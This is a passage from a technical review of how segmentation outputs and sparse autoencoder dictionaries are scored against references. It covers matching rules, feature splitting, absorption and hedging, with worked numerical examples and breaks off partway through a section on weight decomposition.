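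The rules were compared with human judgement on 500 pairs of machine segmentations. For each image, ten people picked the best three and worst three of 17 candidates, and each pair contained one from the good group and one from the bad. Another 70 people then said which of the two was better, and the table gives the percentage of pairs on which each score agreed with them. The first 200 pairs come from a new collection with an average of 10.7 human segmentations per image, and the other 300 come from BSDS500, which averages 5.4.

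| Score | New collection | BSDS500 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Rand index | 78% | 80% |
| Their distance, averaged over references | 83% | 40% |
| Their distance, worst reference | 80% | 46% |
| Their distance, best reference | 82% | 39% |
| Their distance, composed reference | 84% | 83% |

On the new collection, the composed reference beats simple averaging by only three pairs out of 200. The large difference on BSDS500 is hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall in the other scores to the smaller number of references, but that does not explain why a score would do worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The probabilistic Rand index, which also averages over people, got 80% of the same pairs right. The experiment shows that composition improved results for this particular distance measure, but it is weaker evidence that composition beats averaging in general.

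Local mixing can also give high scores to answers that nobody would accept. Suppose the first puppy, the second puppy and the background lie side by side in that order. Ann draws one line between the second puppy and the background, and Dee draws one between the puppies. Copying both lines gives Ben's answer, which is reasonable. But the method can also copy from Dee's blank area where Ann drew her line, and from Ann's where Dee drew hers. The composed reference then has no lines, and an algorithm that treats the whole picture as one segment matches it perfectly. On a full-sized photograph, switching from one person to the other in the middle of the second puppy adds almost no penalty, because neither drew anything there. The confidence weight reduces the credit near the two missing lines but does not make it negative.

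Composition is safest when people's choices in different places are independent, as with Ben's puppies and Cal's background. Ann's and Dee's choices are linked, because the line each person draws is a reason to leave out the other's line.

### Matching the whole range of answers

In medicine, users may need to know how experts disagree. Four radiologists marked each lung scan in the public LIDC-IDRI collection, and they often disagreed about whether a spot was abnormal. A doctor who sees only the most common outline would not learn that one of the four had marked nothing. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, therefore trained a model to produce many masks for the same scan, each appearing about as often as experts would draw it.

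They scored it with the generalised energy distance, which compares two collections of masks:

D² = 2·E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

E is an average, S and S′ are masks from the model, Y and Y′ are masks from the experts, and d is 1 − IoU. The first term measures how far the model's masks are from the experts'. The other two subtract the spread within each collection, so that a model does not lose points because the experts differ. Lower is better, and the distance is zero when the two collections have the same masks in the same proportions. Two blank masks have a distance of zero, so the model gets credit for agreeing that there is no lesion.

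In *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities*, Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2019) later objected that this measure "unduly rewards sample diversity" when the model's masks fit badly. Suppose all four experts draw the same outline. One model returns the same mediocre mask four times, with an IoU of 0.3, so its energy distance is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Another returns four masks that miss the lesion completely and do not overlap one another. Its first term is 2, but subtracting the spread among its masks, 0.75, gives a distance of 1.25, which is a better score than the first model's.

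Their replacement, Hungarian-matched IoU, is named after the algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two sets:

HM-IoU = max over pairings π of (1/K) · Σ IoU(Sₖ, Y₍π₍ₖ₎₎)

K is the number of pairs, and π assigns a different expert mask to each model mask. If the sets differ in size, both are repeated until they are the same size, so 16 model masks are matched with four copies of each expert's mask. In the example above, the mediocre model scores 0.3 and the scattered one scores 0.

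One-to-one pairing also differs from a free best match, which takes the best prediction for each expert and lets several experts share it. Suppose three experts draw the same outline and the fourth leaves the scan blank:

| The model's four masks | Free best match | Hungarian-matched IoU | Energy distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outlines, one blank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Four outlines | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
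| One outline, three blanks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Free matching gives the last model full marks even though it has the proportions backwards, because one correct outline can be matched to three experts. One-to-one matching allows that outline to be matched to only one of them.

Training on a free match leads to the same problem. The 2018 paper tested models that produce several outputs and give nearly all the training weight to the one closest to the reference, similar to how SAM is trained. Kohl and colleagues randomly relabelled street scenes so that each had 32 valid versions with known frequencies, from 0.5% to 10.9%. The models with several outputs found some versions but not their frequencies, and only the Probabilistic U-Net came close to the right frequencies for all 32.

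On the lung scans, the 2019 hierarchical model scored a Hungarian-matched IoU of 0.53, slightly above the Probabilistic U-Net's 0.50. On the 638 test images in which all four experts had marked a lesion, it scored 0.47 against 0.37. The gap is smaller in the overall average because many scans have blank expert masks, and a model scores a perfect 1 for each blank mask it pairs with a blank prediction, however badly it draws outlines. The experts' masks were also not fully independent. Each radiologist saw the others' anonymous markings and could revise their own before the final version, so the masks the models had to match may vary less than the radiologists' first opinions did.

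A more recent paper, *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), separates two reasons for disagreement. Its model has one variable for how a particular expert tends to draw and another for what is unclear in the scan. The model should produce varied masks for the same scan, and also masks that match a named expert's own annotation. The second requirement is stricter than Hungarian matching because the pairing is fixed in advance. A model that produced the right four masks but attributed them to the wrong experts would have a perfect Hungarian-matched IoU and would still fail this requirement. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both requirements, on the lung scans and on a set of throat cancer images.

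### What each rule presupposes

Averaging scores across references makes sense only if there is a good compromise between the references. There is none between Topic and Language, the dictionaries that divide 60 mathematics texts by subject and by language. With both divisions as references, Topic, Language and the six-way division by both at once all have a probabilistic Rand index of 0.74. Any answer earns exactly half a point on each pair of texts where the references disagree, so scores can differ only on pairs where they agree.

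Under best-match scoring, one good answer is enough. With the same pairwise comparison, Topic and Language each score 1.00, the six-way division scores 0.81 and a single mathematics group scores 0.51. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to find one valid division, but a method that finds Topic gets no extra credit for also finding Language.

Composition assumes that people's choices can be mixed from place to place. The method of Peng and colleagues uses neighbouring pixels to limit the mixing, but a collection of texts has no such layout. Someone could still divide the algebra texts by language and leave the geometry and analysis texts undivided. Whether that is reasonable or arbitrary depends on what the divisions are for.

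Distribution matching assumes that the references cover all the valid answers in the right proportions. One dictionary can cover both Topic and Language, but the proportions are harder to carry over from medical imaging. On a lung scan, three outlines and one blank estimate how many experts would call the tissue abnormal, whereas three topic lists and one language list might only reflect which lists somebody happened to collect.

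## What do current feature-recovery metrics count as correct?

Researchers who score dictionaries usually have a single reference, whereas segmentation benchmarks often have several people's segmentations of each photograph. With only one reference, researchers cannot average over disagreement or score each dictionary against the reference it matches best. A dictionary's rank therefore depends heavily on which features the reference lists and on the matching rule.

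References mainly come from directions that researchers plant in artificial activations, the state of a board game, and labels that people attach to texts or images.

### Directions planted in artificial data

To build each artificial activation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first draw which of the 16,384 features are active, making some much more common than others and adding mild correlations. They then impose a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Finally, they scale each active feature's direction by a strength and add the scaled directions together in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at once. They train dictionaries of only 4,096 latents on these activations, because they assume that dictionaries for real language models also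 have fewer latents than the model has features.

The simplest score finds the closest latent for each planted direction and averages the similarities:

mean max cosine = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)|

Here N is the number of features, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and wⱼ is the direction of latent j. The score goes back to *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture that tested whether a one-layer autoencoder could recover known features from toy activations. The score allows several features to match the same latent and does not penalize latents that match no feature.

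This score makes sense only if the reference lists the right directions. Suppose a network represents an algebra text by adding a mathematics direction and an algebra direction of equal length, at right angles to each other. A latent that is active on algebra texts and adds both directions at once has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. If the reference treats the sum as the algebra direction, the same latent scores 1. The synthetic benchmark lists parent and child directions separately, so a latent that combines them scores lower.

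Some researchers count a feature as recovered if its best cosine passes a threshold, but they choose different thresholds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 0.8. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses 0.95, and its 200 training runs recovered 215 of a possible 51,200 features, or 0.42%. The median feature's best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, so many features had partial matches that didn't count. The threshold only partly explains the low recovery rate. The autoencoders also used about ten times as many active latents as they should have, although they rebuilt their inputs almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues warn against treating percentages from studies with different generators and matching rules as a common recovery rate.

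One-to-one assignment with the Hungarian algorithm stops features from sharing a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the average cosine of the matched pairs the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) · Σ |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)|, summed over the matched pairs

L is the number of latents. Because the formula divides by the smaller of L and the number of features, the 12,288 features left without a partner don't affect the score. A dictionary could score 1 by finding any 4,096 features, however rare. The benchmark also reports uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by L.

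*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal behind one-to-one matching. An autoencoder fully recovers the features if its latents always have the same values as the features, ignoring order and any extra latents that stay at zero. A dictionary that replaces one feature with three narrower latents fails this test, even if the three together are active on exactly the right inputs.

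### Correct directions, silent latents

Cui and colleagues prove that autoencoders generally fail their test unless two features are very rarely active at once. The proof covers a simplified autoencoder and particular arrangements of the feature directions. In one example, three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the activation has only two dimensions. The last two features point in opposite directions along the same dimension, so the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. An optimal autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. All of its directions are exactly right, so any cosine score would be perfect, even though the second value should be 1.0 and the third 0.8.

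Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for silent latents in trained autoencoders. A toy network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, representing 22 and dropping the other ten. Bal trained two autoencoders with 128 latents each on the network's activations, a good one that allowed four active latents at a time and a deliberately degraded one that allowed 13. For each feature, Bal took the latent with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature and checked whether the latent was ever active.

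In the good autoencoder, all 22 features passed the threshold, but two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active for their feature. In the degraded autoencoder, 18 features passed, and three had matched latents that were never active for them.

All five cases have the same cause. In the good autoencoder, for example, features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions and share one latent. A latent's weight can't go below zero, so this one is active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. The cosine is scored without its sign, so the latent counts as recovering both features. Keeping the sign would reveal the error. One-to-one assignment would stop the latent from counting twice, but Bal deliberately avoided it because it would also hide that two features share a latent.

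Bal's abstract reports a much higher figure, with silent latents for up to 77% of the features that passed the threshold in a degraded autoencoder. Shi and colleagues repeat this figure, but it is wrong. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 best matches were silent, whether or not they passed. Bal's paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92, and on average only about 11% of features (two or three out of 22) passed with those settings. When Bal retrained the autoencoder with the same settings, 18 passed. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the near-perfect matches with silent latents still show that a high cosine doesn't prove recovery.

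In a small check on a real model, GPT-2 Small, Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and estimated a direction for each from the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine similarity with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents did not activate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

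Scores for direction and activity can also favour different dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that on the synthetic benchmark, MCC stayed high as the number of active latents grew, while the F1 score for activity fell after a certain point in most designs.

### Board positions as a reference

An F1 score for activity depends on whether the average is taken over latents or over reference features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents, pairing each with its closest feature, so a feature that is not the closest match for any latent doesn't affect the score. The best design reached about 0.88. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations with the correct answers, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

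Karvonen and colleagues average over the reference instead, so missing features count but surplus latents don't. They call the result coverage:

coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ max F1(latent, g), summed over the statements g in G

G is the list of statements about the board. It has 768 statements for chess and 128 for Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of the same size. The maximum is over all latents.

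Their other score, board reconstruction, tests whether someone could work out the whole position from the latents. In 1,000 games, the researchers find every statement that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. They then take another 1,000 games and mark a statement as true whenever any of its precise latents is active. Finally, they compute F1 for each position and average over positions. The best results were:

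| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In chess, the dictionaries trail the probes by 0.50 on coverage but only 0.13 on reconstruction. Much of this difference probably arises because reconstruction combines latents, whereas coverage uses only the best single latent for each feature. Suppose four latents each detect a different quarter of the positions with a knight on F3, with no false alarms. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 for coverage is 0.40. Board reconstruction combines all four and makes no errors. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces can also help predict each piece, although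 it misses many positions in which that piece is on its square.

Coverage gives every statement equal weight, so a king in the middle of the board counts as much as a king on its starting square. The reconstruction score averages over positions, so rare placements hardly affect it, and its sharp precision cut-off means that a latent with a precision of 0.94 contributes nothing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that other ways of rebuilding the board might give qualitatively different results, so 0.85 is not simply the share of the board that the dictionary contains.

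A high reconstruction score may not require a representation of the board. Shi and colleagues point to a control in the chess study that used the network's first layer, where probes find little information about the position. Reconstruction there was 0.52 when the score included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it left them out. Many pieces stay where they began, especially early in a game, so a latent that detects the opening moves could predict many of their positions.

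Even when the location of every chess piece is known, the pieces can be described either by color or by whether they belong to the player about to move. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track "my king" rather than "the white king". They took activations only from just before White's moves, when the two descriptions agree. With equal numbers of positions before Black's moves, a perfect latent for "my knight on F3" would detect only about half of the white knights on that square, so its F1 for "white knight on F3" could be no higher than about 0.67. The restriction sensibly kept the test simple, but it also removed a case in which the reference and the network divide the same positions differently.

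### Labelled concepts and probes with a few latents

Ordinary text has no equivalent of a game board to check features against, so benchmarks use data sets that people have labelled by properties such as language or profession. Sparse probing selects the k latents that best predict a label, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy. SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, originally used a handful of labelled data sets, and a later version of its probing test uses 113. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls sparse probing with k = 1 the most direct test of whether a single direction matches a human concept.

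With k = 1, a dictionary scores best if it has one latent for each label. With a larger k, splitting a label across several latents lowers the score much less. If half of the texts in a test are about mathematics, the Coarse dictionary classifies every text correctly with its single mathematics latent. Topic's algebra latent detects half of the mathematics texts, giving an accuracy of 0.75, and Language's English latent detects 60%, giving 0.80. With k = 3, all three dictionaries can reach an accuracy of 1.

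Probing also gives considerable credit to latents that are too broad. If the label is "algebra" and half of the test texts are algebra, with the rest drawn evenly from the other 70 texts, Coarse has an accuracy of 0.79. It has no latent that separates algebra from geometry, but it classifies the non-mathematics texts correctly.

Evidence from synthetic data suggests that the best k depends on how the labels relate to the network's features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives the example of "is letter L", which a network might represent with separate features for the capital and lowercase letters. When a label matched one planted feature, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and MCC was 0.70 with one latent (k = 1) and 0.49 with 16 (k = 16). When a label combined two or three features, the correlation was 0.48 with one latent and 0.87 with 16. Nobody knows how many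 features make up each human label in a real network, so no choice of k is obviously right.

The drop to 0.49 is probably because the probes were almost perfectly accurate. With 16 latents, almost every dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probe can also learn its own cut-off for each latent, so a latent that is weakly active on many wrong inputs doesn't necessarily lose accuracy.

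Vision researchers have similar references, in which people mark the parts of an image that show a concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares individual latents with such annotations but argues that "no single score can establish SAE quality" because nobody can observe the concepts that generate the activations. It therefore also measures reconstruction and whether the latents' activity is spatially coherent.

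### How the matching rule reverses a ranking

The 100 texts show how much these choices matter. Each latent in Coarse, Topic and Language detects its own group without error. If the reference contains only "mathematics", Coarse has a best-latent F1 of 1. Topic's best latent is algebra, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 30/60, so its F1 is 0.67. Language's best latent is English, with a recall of 36/60 and an F1 of 0.75, the same score that a latent active on all 100 texts would get.

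Now let the reference contain algebra, geometry and analysis. Topic matches it exactly. For the other two dictionaries, the F1 of every possible pair is:

| Latent | Algebra (30 texts) | Geometry (20) | Analysis (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: mathematics (60 texts) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Language: English (36) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Language: French (24) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Under free best matching, Coarse can match its one latent to all three subjects, for a mean score of 0.48. Language matches its English latent to all three and gets 0.41. Under one-to-one assignment, Coarse can match only algebra, and the two unmatched subjects score zero, so its mean falls to 0.67/3 = 0.22. Language can match English to algebra and French to geometry, for a mean of (0.55 + 0.36)/3 = 0.30.

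| Reference and matching rule | Coarse | Topic | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, best latent | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Three subjects, best latent for each | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Three subjects, one to one, unmatched subjects score 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Three subjects, one to one, averaged over matched pairs only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Changing the reference moves Topic from last place to first. Changing only the matching rule makes Language overtake Coarse, even though Language's latents identify a text's subject only as mathematics. Language benefits from having two latents to assign.

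The last row divides by the number of pairs, as the MCC formula does, and puts Coarse ahead again. Language loses points for its weaker second pair, while Coarse isn't penalized for the subjects it can't match. This effect distorts comparisons between a small dictionary and a large one, but not between dictionaries of the same size, such as those in the synthetic benchmark.

A language-based reference produces the same reversal. If it lists English mathematics and French mathematics, Coarse scores higher than Topic under free matching (0.66 to 0.49) but lower under one-to-one assignment with zeros for unmatched items (0.38 to 0.45).

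The scores also don't show why a match is imperfect. Topic's algebra latent scores 0.67 against mathematics because it covers only half the concept, though it has no false alarms. The faulty geometry latent also scores 0.67 against geometry, but it has both misses and false alarms.

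## Is feature splitting an error or a finer description?

When the reference lists only "mathematics", Topic scores lower than Coarse because it splits the concept among three latents. The lower score is fair if the network has a single mathematics feature that the autoencoder split needlessly, but unfair if the network itself treats algebra, geometry and analysis differently. Some of the splits researchers have found look harmless and others look arbitrary. In a more troublesome case, a general latent remains but stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover.

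### Four explanations of the same latents

Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "the" in different kinds of writing. They suggested that the network might have a very large number of closely related features, which a small dictionary summarises. If so, the finest latents are closest to the real features, and splitting is an improvement.

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till (2024) argued that the simpler properties are the network's real features. The network may have one feature for "the" and another for mathematical writing, and the latent for "the" in mathematics combines them. Training encourages such combinations because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. A wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in topology, so its latents become more specific even if the network has no features that specific.

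Both levels may be real. A network could use a general mathematics feature to choose a formal style and a topology feature to predict the word "manifold". Or the split may match nothing in the network and exist only because the pieces lower the training loss.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the finest latents are real, they should have separate effects on the network's behaviour. If they are combinations, a few simpler directions should be enough to rebuild each one. If the training objective alone is responsible, splits should also appear in artificial data whose features have no finer parts.

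### Splits in data with nothing to split

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* includes an artificial example with only two groups of activations. Each 100-dimensional activation is random noise added to either μ or −μ, where μ is a fixed vector of length 2. It is possible to tell the groups apart more than 95% of the time. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one along μ and one along −μ, and an autoencoder with only two latents learns roughly this solution over a range of sparsity penalties.

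Makelov and colleagues compared the best two-latent dictionary of this kind with a dictionary of 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same two-group distribution. They adjusted only the overall scale to suit each sparsity penalty. The random dictionary had the lower training loss at every penalty up to the point where the two-latent dictionary was active on fewer than 2% of the examples. Overfitting cannot explain this, because they had not fitted the random directions to a training set. Autoencoders with many latents, trained on the same data, also learned solutions with many active latents.

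So training can reward a split that reflects no real distinction. The example is weaker evidence about language models, because noise accounts for 100 of its 104 units of average squared length, so a dictionary can gain mostly by reconstructing noise. In real activations, the variation within a group may instead consist of other features worth finding.

The ten or more latents that Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders used for the order of two names in GPT-2 Small are harder to dismiss. The researchers also built a dictionary from labels by averaging the activations for each order and for each name in each role, which gave them one vector per order. When they swapped one order vector for the other, the model's prediction matched the one it made with activations from a sentence in the opposite order more than 80% of the time. They could also change the order with the autoencoders, but only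 by editing more latents. The network therefore responds to name order as a single two-way property, whatever else the ten latents may track.

The same autoencoders also missed other information, which shows that extra latents do not automatically represent what a dictionary lacks. At one site, they had latents for almost every recipient's name but never for more than 22 of the 216 possible givers' names, even with thousands of latents. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer, and shrinking them made latents for more givers' names appear.

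In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied features that vary continuously instead of being on or off. They trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle. As the number of latents grew, the autoencoders divided the circle into smaller arcs, each with its own latent, and the loss kept falling slightly. The boundaries between arcs are arbitrary. Rotating all the arcs by half an arc's width would give an equally good dictionary, in which each arc covers half of each of two neighboring arcs from the first dictionary.

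They then asked how training would share out N latents among many features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has nᵢ latents, the total loss is

loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

For an on-off feature, the loss L falls once, when the feature gets its first latent. For a continuous feature, L may keep falling in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of latents the feature has. Suppose all the features are continuous and the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of different features represented by a dictionary of N latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents would represent only about 6.3 times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features.

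Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They also found a reassuring exception when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. In that case, the autoencoders did not divide the circle into ever finer arcs, and the loss soon levelled off.

### How a general latent falls silent

Feature absorption can occur when one feature is active only if another is. For example, a child feature for algebra might be active only when its parent feature, mathematics, is. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved in *A is for Absorption* that the usual sparsity penalty rewards absorption.

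Let the network represent mathematics by a vector m and algebra by a vector a, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for an algebra text is m + a, and for any other mathematics text it is m. The dictionary has a mathematics latent and an algebra latent. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

- The mathematics latent has the weight x·(m − δa), or zero if that is negative, and adds the direction m.
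- The algebra latent has the weight x·a, or zero if that is negative, and adds the direction a + δm.

| Text | Mathematics latent | Algebra latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics but not algebra | 1 | 0 | m |
| Algebra | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)m + a + δm = m + a |

The reconstruction is exact for every value of δ. But the sparsity penalty, which adds up the weights, falls as δ grows. If p is the share of texts about algebra and q is the share about other mathematics, the average penalty is

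p(2 − δ) + q

In the collection of 100 texts, 30 are about algebra and 30 about other mathematics, so p and q are both 0.3. The penalty falls from 0.90 without absorption to 0.60 with complete absorption. The proof lets directions have any length, but many autoencoders fix their length at 1. With that constraint, the algebra latent needs a larger weight, but the penalty still falls from 0.90 to 0.72.

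When absorption is complete, the mathematics latent does not activate on any of the 30 algebra texts. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see nothing wrong, since they are all about mathematics.

The proof covers only solutions of this form, so it shows that absorption lowers the training loss, not that training will always produce it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small autoencoders on four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate when the child was present.

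Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent had a weight of 0.22 instead of 1.00 on a typical input with both features, and did not activate if the parent was somewhat weaker than usual. When the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a weight of 0.67 on inputs with both. A metric that counts any activity above zero as "on" would miss most of this reduction.

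### Testing absorption with first letters

The first letter of a word is a useful test case because the right answer is certain. Chanin and colleagues asked the language model Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then tested public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No dictionary's first-letter latents matched the probes' average F1 score. These latents had high precision but low recall in the sparsest dictionaries, and the reverse in the least sparse ones.

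One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active. It therefore added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

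Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the "short" latent, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was using the letter information inside the "short" latent, which is strong evidence that the dictionary still contained this information.

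To measure how often this happens, they used a three-step procedure:

1. Find the latents that track a letter together. A further latent joins the group only if it raises the F1 score of a small probe by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which the whole group is silent.
3. Estimate how much each remaining active latent contributes to naming the right letter. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

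The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly identifies as having that letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including several they trained on two other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

The first step prevents harmless splits from counting as absorption. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lower-case l. Neither latent alone covered the letter, but a probe using both did much better than a probe using one. Chanin and colleagues did not consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

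The measured absorption rate is probably too low. It misses words whose letter information is spread over several absorbing latents, and words on which the main latent is still weakly active. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the text. The thresholds came from manual inspection, so the exact rates are less informative than the comparison between dictionaries. Spelling may be unusually favourable to absorption, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and few topics are tied together so strictly.

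### When a dictionary has too few latents

Absorption reduces the number of active latents when the dictionary has a separate latent for each feature. Hedging happens when the dictionary is too narrow to represent both features separately. Shi and colleagues list hedging, splitting and absorption among the known failures of these methods.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for mathematics but none for French. In the collection of 100 texts, 24 of the 60 mathematics texts are in French. Let 4 of the other 40 be in French as well. French is then more common in mathematics texts (40%) than elsewhere (10%), so knowing that a text is about mathematics helps to predict its language. If the network adds a vector r for French, the direction that minimises the reconstruction error is not m but

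m + (0.4 − 0.1)·r = m + 0.3r

The other 0.1r comes from the constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. If r has length 1, mixing French into the mathematics latent lowers the average squared error in the French direction from 0.20 to 0.18. The mixing does not depend on a sparsity penalty, and it would disappear if French were equally common in both groups.

A metric could easily miss this. The latent is still active on exactly the 60 mathematics texts, so its F1 score is 1, and its cosine similarity with m is 0.96. But using the latent to make the model write about mathematics would also push the model slightly towards French.

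Adding a French latent removes the cause of hedging. But a wider dictionary also has room for more specific latents that can absorb general ones, so both narrow and wide dictionaries can introduce errors. We can't assume that a coarse latent is a faithful general feature or that a fine one is a needless fragment.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed two ways to find out what the extra latents in a wide dictionary contain. In stitching, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how each one changed the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent held information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent duplicated information already there, and they had to remove the old latents that matched it.

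Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by their directions. For GPT-2 Small, a latent in the larger dictionary counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were novel. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

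Widening a dictionary therefore does more than split existing latents. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the matching ones. The mean squared error was 2.72 for the smaller dictionary and 1.46 for the larger. Some of the swapped latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, so they looked more like combinations than like pieces of one latent.

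The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is a practical shortcut and does not cleanly separate new information from old. If a small dictionary has only a mathematics latent, a pure algebra latent has a cosine similarity of 0 with it and counts as novel. An algebra latent that has fully absorbed mathematics has a similarity of 0.71 and barely counts as a match, although it contains the same new information about algebra. The number of novel latents therefore depends partly on how much absorption has occurred.

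Their other method was to train a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It rebuilt the directions of 49,152 latents from 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

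The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports Till's view that many fine latents are combinations of simpler ones.

The network may still have a feature for Einstein. The other 45% of the variance may include whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists, and a network needs that information to recall facts about one person. A direction can be close to a sum of simpler ones and still have its own effect on the output. Rebuilding a direction from simpler ones doesn't test what the network does with it, so it can't settle whether the feature exists. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large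 dictionaries.

Till had proposed a different test, penalising latents for pointing in similar directions. If a network really has many closely related features, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. A reader who tried this on a one-layer model reported that the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. That small loss fits Till's explanation, but it comes from one quick experiment.

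### A method whose parts stop multiplying

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and train a function to estimate which subcomponents are necessary for each input. The training favours using as few subcomponents as possible. It also requires the network's output to stay about the same when the unnecessary ones are removed in many different combinations, some random and some chosen to do the most damage.

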